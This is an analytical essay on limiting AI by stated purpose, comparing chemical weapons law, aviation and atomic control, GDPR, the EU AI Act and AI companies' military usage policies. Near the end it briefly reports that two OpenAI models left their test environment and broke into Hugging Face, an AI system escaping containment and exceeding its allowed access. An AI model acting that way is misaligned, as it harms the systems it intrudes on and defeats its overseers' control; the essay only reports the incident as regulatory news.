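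Chesterman's objection that the internet's openness also helped surveillance to spread is fair, for the reasons already given. He suggests that Harding could have written about weapons of mass destruction instead, which have "largely remained unused and in state hands". For technologies that brought wide benefits, he would have looked at water, sanitation and electricity.

Harding would probably resist the comparison with weapons, since she thinks that treating AI as a weapon makes cooperation harder. Ferguson shows that it need not, because he starts from the nuclear standoff of the late 1950s and early 1960s and ends by calling for AI arms control between the United States and China. Chesterman himself gives a stronger reason for caution. Nuclear energy depends on a well-defined set of techniques and on particular materials that only some countries have. Atomic bombs are also expensive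 to build and difficult to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither.

### The process behind the rules

Harding wrote in 2020 that the lessons of the past "cannot be simply superimposed onto the present". The clearest theme in her cases was whether political leaders took charge. She would therefore probably answer Chesterman that governments should act early, bring in people from outside the industry and settle what they can, but need not copy specific rules such as the fourteen-day limit on embryo research or the ban on weapons in orbit.

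This answers much of the criticism. A committee like Warnock's could study AI regardless of what has happened to spaceflight since 1967. But one of Harding's four principles is to embrace limitations, so she wants the process to end in limits, and somebody has to enforce them. If AI lacks a workable equivalent of the HFEA, a good process could produce a report that changes very little.

The process also needs willing leaders. Chesterman notes that Harding's book urges the public to get involved but gives much of the credit to Warnock, Margaret Thatcher, Al Gore and three American presidents. Harding says the political will to lead is missing today. She told Khalili that countries should look for even small things to work on together, because the ability to cooperate weakens without use.

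Such limits may also come too late for AI. In Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty*, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation points out that algorithms, unlike the rockets of the 1960s, are already everywhere. He wants a standing body to adjust the rules, since the first ones will go out of date.

Starting late makes limits harder to achieve, but people can be too pessimistic about it. Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, a podcast interview, opens with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1965 he said it was twenty years too late to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Since then, the number of countries that have them has grown only from five to nine.

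### A weapon defined by its purpose

Among weapons of mass destruction, chemical weapons are the most comparable to AI, because many of their ingredients are ordinary industrial products. The limit on them also came late, as the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, some eighty years after armies used chlorine gas in the First World War.

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list, unless somebody makes, keeps or uses it for a purpose the Convention allows, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention. The same applies to precursors, the chemicals used to make toxic ones. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It lets the ban cover poisons that nobody had invented when the negotiators wrote it, and a rule for AI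 would likewise need to cover systems that didn't exist when it was written.

The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a specialist blog post, sets out the four kinds of allowed purpose:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that don't rely on poisoning as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

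This is formally a list of permitted purposes, but "other peaceful purposes" is so broad that in practice the Convention forbids little except deliberate harm by poison. It can still draw fine distinctions, such as allowing police to use tear gas on a rioting crowd but forbidding an army to use the same gas as a method of warfare.

Under the definition, the chlorine a waterworks uses to kill germs is not a weapon, because that purpose is peaceful. The same gas legally becomes a chemical weapon when someone sets a cylinder of it aside to drop on a village, even before the attack happens.

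The Convention also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit the purpose its owner gives, which inspectors can check without knowing the owner's intentions. A town waterworks that treats 15 million litres a day with two milligrams of chlorine per litre needs 30 kilograms a day, or about 11 tonnes a year. If inspectors found 200 tonnes there, the manager would have to explain the excess. But a one-tonne cylinder would fit the stated purpose, and it holds enough chlorine to kill people.

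### What inspectors can check

For day-to-day verification, the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Negotiators chose the chemicals based on their toxicity, past military use and commercial usefulness, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, an official Indian guide from the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no use except as weapons, and states may make only small amounts of them under strict supervision. Schedule 2 contains important precursors with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses on a large scale.

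States declare their work with scheduled chemicals, and inspectors visit the plants to check that the declarations are complete and accurate. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these visits as cooperative events, not investigations. Members may send Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only to other members, and a non-member that buys a Schedule 3 chemical must certify what it is for and promise not to pass it on. Each member must also make it a crime for people and companies to do what the Convention forbids states to do.

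A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, and the other has no right to refuse. This power is far stronger than anything in space law. But no government requested such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and a correct one might start a crisis.

Chlorine isn't on any of the schedules. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, and The Trench argues that this volume makes any inspection system impossible. The negotiators also didn't expect anyone to choose it as a weapon again. So although the ban covers every poison, inspectors mostly look at those with few other uses. They can usually establish the purpose of chlorine only after somebody has used it.

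This is what happened in Syria, which joined the Convention in October 2013. According to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), investigators have since repeatedly confirmed that government forces used chemical weapons and that armed groups carried out some attacks. Chlorine was among the weapons. Syria's declarations were also incomplete. In August 2026, under the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 bombs from his undeclared stocks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

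The other members' main penalty was to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021. They restored those rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Losing a vote is a mild punishment for gassing civilians, and Syria's conduct changed because its government fell.

In March 2018 someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blames Russia, which denies it. Novichoks were not yet on any schedule, so a ban based only on the schedules would have missed them, but the purpose test covered them. The Trench notes that Russia tends to stress the schedules over the purpose test.

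Despite these breaches, the Convention has achieved a lot. By July 2023, every state that had declared a chemical weapons stockpile had destroyed it under inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. It still probably made biological weapons less important, according to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, because governments and scientists could not admit to working on them. Inspection also needs steady funding. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warned in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

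A purpose test could work for chemical weapons because inspectors had physical things to check. The worst agents have hardly any harmless uses, plants and stockpiles take up space, and an attack leaves victims and residues that laboratories can analyse. Chemical companies also make far more money from ordinary products than they could from poison gas. A general-purpose AI model is more like chlorine than sarin, because nearly all of its uses are harmless and someone who wants to do harm can use the same version as everyone else.

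### Two plans that failed

Harding's three histories describe limits that people managed to agree on. Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2023), which Chesterman reviews together with her book, describes attempts to transfer control of aviation and atomic energy from governments to international organisations. The campaigners, many of them British and American, failed both times.

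Between the world wars, people worried that a country could turn its airliners into bombers, an early version of the dual-use problem. Some therefore wanted international control of civil flying, as well as an international air force to punish aggressors. In 1933 *The Economist* called the case for internationalisation "overwhelming". But many of the proposed global forces would have consisted of particular countries' air forces, usually including the proposer's own, flying under an international flag.

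Support peaked during the Second World War. At the 1944 talks to plan the United Nations, the Soviet delegation raised the idea of an international air force, but the delegates settled for a promise that states would make their own forces available. Article 43 of the UN Charter required governments to negotiate the details "as soon as possible", but as *Silicon Sovereigns* points out, they have never concluded any such agreement.

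Atomic energy followed a similar course. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The Americans wanted the controls in place before they gave up their bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. By 1953 President Eisenhower offered almost the reverse of international ownership. Under his "Atoms for Peace" plan, countries would receive nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful use in exchange for renouncing the bomb.

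The arrangements that survived in both fields were more modest. Governments kept their air forces and reactors, but agreed on common rules for civil flights and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect many of the reactors. This supports Harding's view that a treaty can succeed by requiring little. It also counts against plans for a powerful international AI agency, at least while the leading countries think they are ahead or could get ahead. Chesterman sees no desire for one. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN members asked only for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's own work on AI.

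Aviation had an advantage that AI lacks, because airlines, passengers and governments all want planes not to crash. In Computer Weekly, the digital entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox cites aviation as an industry where safety and innovation go together, and she is right about its record. But the agreement that made this possible only had to cover how to fly safely, not what people may fly for.

### Which conditions AI meets

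AI most resembles the successful cases in that few companies can build a leading model. Ferguson's highest count is a dozen, and he writes that the industry may need up to $9 trillion of investment over five years. A dozen companies could negotiate together, and governments know who they are, which helps with limits on what developers build. But purpose limits mainly govern what customers do, and there are far too many customers to negotiate with. Their suppliers would have to police them, as the NSF expected the networks that joined its backbone to write their own rules.

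Even fewer companies supply the chips. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those. Large American cloud companies use around 70 per cent of them. These companies are chokepoints for chips, much as fertility clinics are for embryos. However, China is trying to build its own supply, and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security says nobody tracks what is probably already a lot of computing power.

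Chips also have properties that inspectors could measure. Fist's precedent is a scanner that American inspectors used at a Soviet missile factory under a 1987 treaty. It X-rayed railway wagons to measure the width of the missiles inside, which was enough to identify a banned type without revealing the rest of the design. Egan says early research suggests that signals such as a chip's power use and activity can help show whether a group of chips is training a model or only running one. Inspectors would not have to read the data to measure these signals. Many chips can also sign a record of what they ran, for users who want to prove it to others.

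If this works, governments could check a limit on training large models, but they could not check a model's purpose in the same way, because a chip would presumably look much the same whether it was training a model to design medicines or poisons. Egan says the methods in the early research cannot yet distinguish one training project from another. A signed record also proves only what one chip did, and the forbidden work may be on a chip that nobody has declared.

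The biggest difference between AI and all the older cases is how easily AI can be copied. Someone who copies a model leaves the original in place and can give the copy to thousands of others, whereas someone who steals a cylinder of chlorine has only that cylinder, and the waterworks soon notices it is missing. For this reason, Egan treats data, algorithms and finished models as much harder to control than chips. Recipes for chemical weapons can also be copied freely, but using one requires the ingredients and a laboratory. A model requires only a computer that can run it, though for the largest models that is still a serious expense.

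As long as a model stays on its supplier's computers, the supplier can judge how customers use it better than a chlorine company can, because it can read what each customer asks for. But harmful and harmless requests can look the same to the supplier. A security tester and a thief may both ask a model to find the weak points in a bank's website, and a correct answer helps them equally. A chlorine inspector can at least compare the amount stored with the size of a town, whereas there is no obvious limit to how many questions about website security a tester might reasonably ask.

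The suppliers also earn money from use. Chesterman argues that AI's users have an interest in limits but no leverage, while the companies have leverage but no interest in sacrificing profit to restrain themselves. Companies have occasionally accepted limits when one firm's mistake could ruin them all. Ferguson recounts that every American nuclear utility joined a common safety body after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. AI companies might do the same after a bad enough accident, but a customer who quietly uses a model for an unapproved purpose doesn't threaten any company's business and usually pays for that use.

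AI also lacks a single agreed goal. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* argues that the comparison with space fails partly because AI will affect every sector, while the space race mostly affected telecommunications and aerospace. Countries want different things from AI. Chesterman writes that many developing countries worry more about being left out than about misuse. A UN advisory body examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred belonged to none.

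The United States and China may be able to agree on a much smaller goal, which is to keep models as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos away from criminals and terrorists. Fist thinks that both countries fear such people will get hold of these models, since an attack on the world's financial system would hurt them both. According to Egan, Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping that working together on safeguards was on the table. In 1967 each superpower gave up something it might never have used so that the other would not have it either. Washington and Beijing would give up even less by keeping these models from criminals, since each could keep its own.

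## Stated purposes in European data and AI law

Two European Union laws that apply to AI depend on stated purposes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to name a purpose before they collect personal data and restricts them to uses compatible with it. Under the AI Act of 2024, a maker's duties depend largely on what it says its system is for. The GDPR can therefore forbid a change of purpose, while the AI Act usually allows one but may then impose new duties.

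### Naming a purpose before collecting data

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, organisations may collect personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". They may not later process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. In effect, each organisation writes its own list of permitted purposes, and regulators hold it to that list.

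Biega and Finck (2021), a computer scientist and a law professor, found in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* that having to specify a purpose limits organisations very little in practice. European regulators consider "improving user experience" too vague, but a video service could write "provide personalized video recommendations" instead and carry on as before. A company can also list purposes it might only want later. Regulators do sometimes act on vague wording. In 2014, the Dutch data protection authority told Google that "the provision of the Google service" was not specific enough.

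The requirement of compatible use is stricter. A shop that asks for an address in order to send a bill cannot use it to recommend products based on where the customer lives. The new purpose need not be identical to the old one, though. Guidance that European regulators issued in 2013 has organisations consider four things:

- how the old and new purposes are related
- the context in which they collected the data, and what people would reasonably expect
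- how sensitive the data are, and how the new use would affect people
- what safeguards they have adopted

### From a patient's records to an insurance premium

Suppose a university hospital records psychiatric consultations so that its doctors can treat the patients. A research team there wants to use the recordings and medical notes to train a model that detects depression from a person's voice.

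The two purposes are close because both concern diagnosing and treating illness. Patients might expect the hospital to learn from its cases, although fewer would expect it to analyse their voices. The data are extremely sensitive, but training the model need not affect the patients, and the hospital can remove names and restrict access. The new use is probably compatible with the original purpose. The GDPR also treats scientific research as compatible if researchers have proper safeguards, though the hospital would still need a specific legal ground for using health data.

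An insurer then asks for the same recordings, to train a model that estimates applicants' risk of mental illness and helps set their premiums. Pricing insurance has little to do with treating a patient, and people who spoke to a psychiatrist in confidence would not expect it. The model could also raise premiums for them and for others like them. The hospital would fail the test even with better security, so it would need the patients' consent or a specific law before it could hand over recordings that identify them.

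However, the insurer has an easier route, which *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) describes with a very similar example. The hospital could give the insurer the trained model instead of the recordings. If the researchers trained it so that nobody can recover information about any patient, the model consists of anonymous data, which the GDPR does not cover, so nobody has to apply the compatibility test to the transfer. The same is true if the hospital hands over a properly anonymised dataset and the insurer trains its own model.

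The GDPR applies again when the insurer runs the model on an applicant's phone call. But the data are now the applicant's, so the purpose for which the hospital recorded its patients no longer matters. The insurer can ask the applicant for consent, and an applicant who refuses might not get insurance.

This gap is smaller if the model isn't really anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. Still, some training methods are designed to make a model anonymous, and a hospital that used them well would be removing the purpose limit by following privacy experts' advice.

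### Whether machine learning makes the rule unworkable

Critics of purpose limitation argue that nobody can know in advance what a large collection of data will be good for. Biega and Finck quote several of them. Two lawyers, Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, wrote in 2016 that the principle "will have to be abandoned". Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova argued that big data can reach its potential only if organisations reuse data repeatedly for different purposes.

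Purposes are harder to state in advance for general models. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that other developers could adapt to specialised tasks after its original training. The paper reports the objection that designers cannot identify every relevant purpose of an AI system at the outset. It still favours keeping the duty to disclose purposes and limiting systems to the purposes disclosed.

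Biega and Finck defend purpose limitation partly by questioning how much data companies need. They cite studies in which extra data about users brought smaller and smaller improvements to personalised search and recommendations. These findings weaken the claim that any limit on data must severely harm machine learning. However, they support collecting less data more than they support keeping to one purpose, and they come mostly from systems that do one job.

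They also suggest a way to measure compatibility. Suppose an outdoor shop collected product ratings to improve its recommendations of hiking gear, and now wants to recommend hiking clothes. If data that improve the gear recommendations also tend to improve the clothing recommendations, one could argue that the purposes are compatible. This test works reasonably well for the shop, but it could give the wrong answer for the hospital, because a model that becomes better at detecting depression may also become better at pricing insurance.

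Exceptions weaken the rule too. The GDPR treats further processing for statistics as compatible with the original purpose, so a company could use its records to predict how many customers will leave next year. That exception would not cover predicting whether a particular customer will leave and then offering that person a discount. Training a general model on everyone's data might count as statistics, even though applying it to one person would not.

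Consent is a larger exception, because an organisation that gets valid consent can use data for an incompatible purpose. Biega and Finck doubt that people usually know what they are agreeing to. In British research from 2019, 63 per cent of people found it acceptable for advertising to pay for online services, but only 36 per cent did after learning that companies use more than people's browsing history to personalise the advertisements. People can withdraw consent later, but removing one person's data from a trained model often means retraining the model from scratch.

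They therefore give purpose limitation a qualified defence. It does not prevent profiling or personalisation, but it makes organisations think about why they need data before collecting any, and it lets careful organisations know that they are acting lawfully. They blame poor guidance and weak enforcement for much of what it fails to do. This defence seems right for a hospital or a shop, which can say what it is building. It is less convincing for the developer of a general language model, who could state the model's purpose precisely only by leaving out most of what it can do.

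### What the maker says a system is for

The AI Act took the idea of an intended purpose from European product law, under which a product's safety is judged against the use its maker describes. Medical devices are the clearest example. A watch sold to measure joggers' pulses is generally not a medical device, but the same watch becomes one if its maker sells it to diagnose an irregular heartbeat. Regulators determine the purpose from the label, instructions and advertising.

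The AI Act defines intended purpose in much the same way, as the intended use that the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system professionally.

A system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is "high-risk". Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and others because of what they are used for. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of such uses. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties will not apply before December 2027.

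Under the AI Act, a bank assistant that answers questions about cards would not be high-risk, but a system that estimates whether a customer will repay a loan would be, even if both used the same model. The Act allows the second use but imposes far more duties on the provider.

If the bank buys a general assistant and turns it into a credit-scoring system, Article 25 makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The original supplier stops being the provider of that system. Under the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the supplier must still give the bank technical documents, tell it about known failures and let it test the system. But the supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It can do this with a sentence in its sales documents, which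 leaves most of the burden on the customer.

The 2026 amendments also limit the weight of a maker's description when AI is part of a regulated product. Software that serves only convenience, such as by shortening the wait for a lift, is not a safety component. But if a fault in the software could make the lift move with its doors open, the software is a safety component whatever the maker calls it.

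### The problem of off-label use

In medicine, a limit on a product's purpose can bind the seller more than the user. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and forbid the company to advertise it for others, but doctors may still prescribe it for those others, a practice called "off-label" prescribing. In 2004 Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty in the United States to promoting its epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses, including bipolar disorder, and agreed to pay more than $430 million. Doctors could lawfully prescribe it for those uses both before and after the case.

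Off-label prescribing often helps patients. Children, for instance, regularly need drugs that companies have tested only on adults. Doctors also have training, a duty to the patient and a licence they can lose, so lawmakers have reasons to trust their judgement. An office manager who uses a chatbot to choose between job applicants may have no comparable training, duty or licence.

The AI Act is stricter than drug law on this point, because a company that changes a system's purpose can take on the maker's duties. But suppose a manager pastes forty CVs into a general assistant, which its maker never sold for hiring, and asks for the best five. Lawyers could argue over whether that request changes the system's intended purpose or merely ignores it. The rejected applicants are unlikely to learn that the manager used the assistant, and the maker may not check for such uses.

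### Uses that the AI Act bans

For a few uses, the AI Act does more than assign duties. Article 5 is a prohibited-use list, and its original eight entries ban, in outline:

- manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques in ways that cause serious harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause serious harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour or character, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
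- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely in public by their faces or other biometric data in real time for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

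Several of these bans depend heavily on the setting. An employer may not use cameras to read its staff's emotions. But a shop that analyses customers' faces and emotional reactions to choose advertisements for them has to put up a clear notice, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The employer and the shop could use identical software, so an inspector would learn little from the code alone.

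The wording of the ban on reading emotions at work leaves room for dispute. Heise's *AI models* mentions a company that offers employers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices. The ban probably covers this software if depression counts as an emotion. A seller could argue that depression is an illness, which might exempt the software from the ban but not from the high-risk rules for hiring.

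The 2026 amendments added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider violates either ban by selling a system intended to generate such material. It also does so if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design or capabilities and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse or filtering its output. A deployer violates either ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

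This avoids relying on the seller's description, so a provider cannot comply just by writing "not for nude images" in its terms while leaving the function easy to use. The amendments still allow developers to build models that can make such images, so the safeguards may fall short of a true scope limit. How far short will depend on what regulators accept as reasonable.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a supplier sells the same system to a bank and an army, the Act covers the sale to the bank but not the army's exclusively military use. Any limits on that use have to come from other laws, company usage policies or contracts.

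### Models with no single purpose

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose. This was hard to apply to a model that can write a poem, correct computer code and summarise a court judgment. If its maker named no high-risk purpose, the model might escape the strictest rules even though thousands of other companies built on it. Legislators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, which continued after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

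The separate rules depend on what a model can do. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other developers can build it into many kinds of product. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

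Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate models on other grounds. The provider must test such a model, reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

These rules govern the model's safety and documentation much more than its purpose. A provider must describe the tasks it intends the model to perform and any acceptable-use policy, but it largely decides what that policy permits. A company that turns the model into a hiring tool falls under the high-risk rules for that tool. Both companies have duties, but the rules set no public list of purposes to which either must limit the model.

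### A purpose attached to the model itself

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, a philosopher and a lawyer, propose to fill the gap shown by the hospital example with a purpose limit on trained models, whether or not the models contain personal data. Their first rule would allow people to train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would require anyone training a model to prove the dataset's original purpose and keep to it.

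In the hospital example, the insurer could no longer use the model, either directly or as part of a larger program. Covering larger programs matters because an insurance program could estimate an applicant's mental health without displaying the result. The proposal would also prevent the insurer from training its own model on an anonymised copy of the data. Developers whose models are prone to dangerous reuse would register them with a supervisory authority, even if the first use was harmless.

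Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give several reasons for acting before anyone misuses a model. Patients who volunteer data for research trust the researchers not to let others use it for different purposes. People who never took part are also at risk, since an insurer can apply the model to anyone whose voice it can record. An applicant may be unable to discover that this has happened, let alone prove it in court. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore treat possession of the model as a form of power that the law should control before any harmful use occurs. They argue that this control would help research, because more people would volunteer if they trusted the limits.

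The proposal is hardest to apply to general models. Their training data come from an enormous number of web pages, written to sell shoes, argue about football or explain chemistry, and nobody could prove that these pages shared an original purpose. A strict regulator would have to forbid most such models, while a lenient one might accept that the developer collected the pages "to train a general-purpose model", in which case the rule would limit almost nothing.

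Another difficulty is that useful research often departs from the original purpose. Biega and Finck give an example of beneficial reuse, in which developers could train software on recordings from voice-controlled devices to predict the speakers' health. The technique is very similar to the one in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's warning about insurers. A rule limiting data to its original purpose would block both the helpful and the harmful use unless somebody had the power to approve exceptions. British embryo research has a procedure for approving them, but a regulator would face far more requests to reuse AI models.

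Critics could also say that the law should control what insurers do instead. The AI Act already lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, so the insurer will have to meet safety requirements once those rules apply. In a later talk, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) still placed the reuse of trained models outside both the GDPR and the AI Act. This is broadly right about passing on an anonymous model, but too sweeping about its later use in insurance. Even so, high-risk status would not forbid that use. If legislators think insurers should never infer mental illness from a voice, a direct ban would be simpler than tracing every model's history.

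The proposal looks most practical for specialised models built from sensitive data, such as hospital records, where the hospital knows what it collected and why. Even then, nothing in a copied model reliably shows its permitted purpose, and an insurer could hide the model inside a larger program. With a register, inspectors would at least know which models to look for and who had them first.

### What applies in December 2026

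EU lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most of the other rules kept their dates.

| Rules in the AI Act | When they apply |
|---|---|
| The original eight bans | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | Since 2 August 2025; models already on sale then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | Since 2 August 2026 |
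| Telling people that they are dealing with AI and disclosing deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026; since 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| The two new bans | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems listed by use, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

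One of the delayed rules gives a company the maker's duties when it changes a system's purpose. So a bank that turns a general assistant into a credit-scoring system today does not yet have those duties, although the GDPR still limits what it can do with customers' data. Even after December 2027, a company may keep selling a model of hiring software that was lawfully on the market before then, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

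The Commission also proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

On paper, the EU now has strong powers over general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Where the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, directly supervises an AI system, it can also enter the company's premises in the EU and copy its records.

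The evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National authorities will do much of the work on high-risk systems, but 高 notes that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, a step due the previous August.

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A month earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

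In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated lab incidents as the first test of the rules. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three civil society groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, wrote an open letter urging the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, to ensure full enforcement of the rules, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The groups also wanted the EU to check companies' claims for itself, since the most demanding duties still depend largely on what providers declare.

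## Limits on military and surveillance uses of AI

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and no treaty governs military AI as a whole. Most limits on how armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI therefore come from the companies that supply it or from governments' own promises.

### What a supplier can enforce

A developer usually states its limits in a usage policy, which customers accept when they sign up. Most usage policies are lists of prohibited uses, which might include building weapons or stalking people. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can monitor requests with software that scores them for risk and can cut off customers who break the policy.

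When a developer delivers a model to a customer's network, it can lose the ability to see how the model is used and to change it or shut it down. Anthropic supplies the US government with Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests, and it cannot change or shut down a model it has delivered. The court called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

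Developers have even less control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Developers never receive these users' requests, so they can't monitor use or close accounts. They can take down the files, but people keep the copies they already have.

The developer can still restrict uses through a licence. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that a large group of volunteer researchers released in 2022, forbids using the model to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the same restrictions. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires users to follow a policy that prohibits military uses and espionage.

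In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models to process military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised. It became known because the researchers published a paper about it, and a more careful army would have kept the work secret. Meta could in principle have sued, but American courts have little power over a Chinese military institute. Restricted licences work best against companies with assets and reputations to lose, which are also the users most likely to comply without being forced to.

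### Pledges that the companies withdrew

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company then quietly removed the phrase, and The Intercept, an American news site, noticed the change. OpenAI still banned using its models to harm people or develop weapons. It said the new wording allowed national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of the year it had agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

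In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles for its use of AI. It promised not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google dropped both promises in February 2025, less than seven years later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security. Someone worried about China's army could find this a good reason to change the policy, but the pledge was meant to hold even when Google had a reason to break it. Google could rewrite it without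 anyone else's agreement.

By the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept later sued for the contract records, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and all four companies.

### The two uses Anthropic excluded

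Anthropic has never opposed military work, and American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024. By January 2026, its usage policy for the military allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The policy had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

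In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include wording similar to "all lawful uses".

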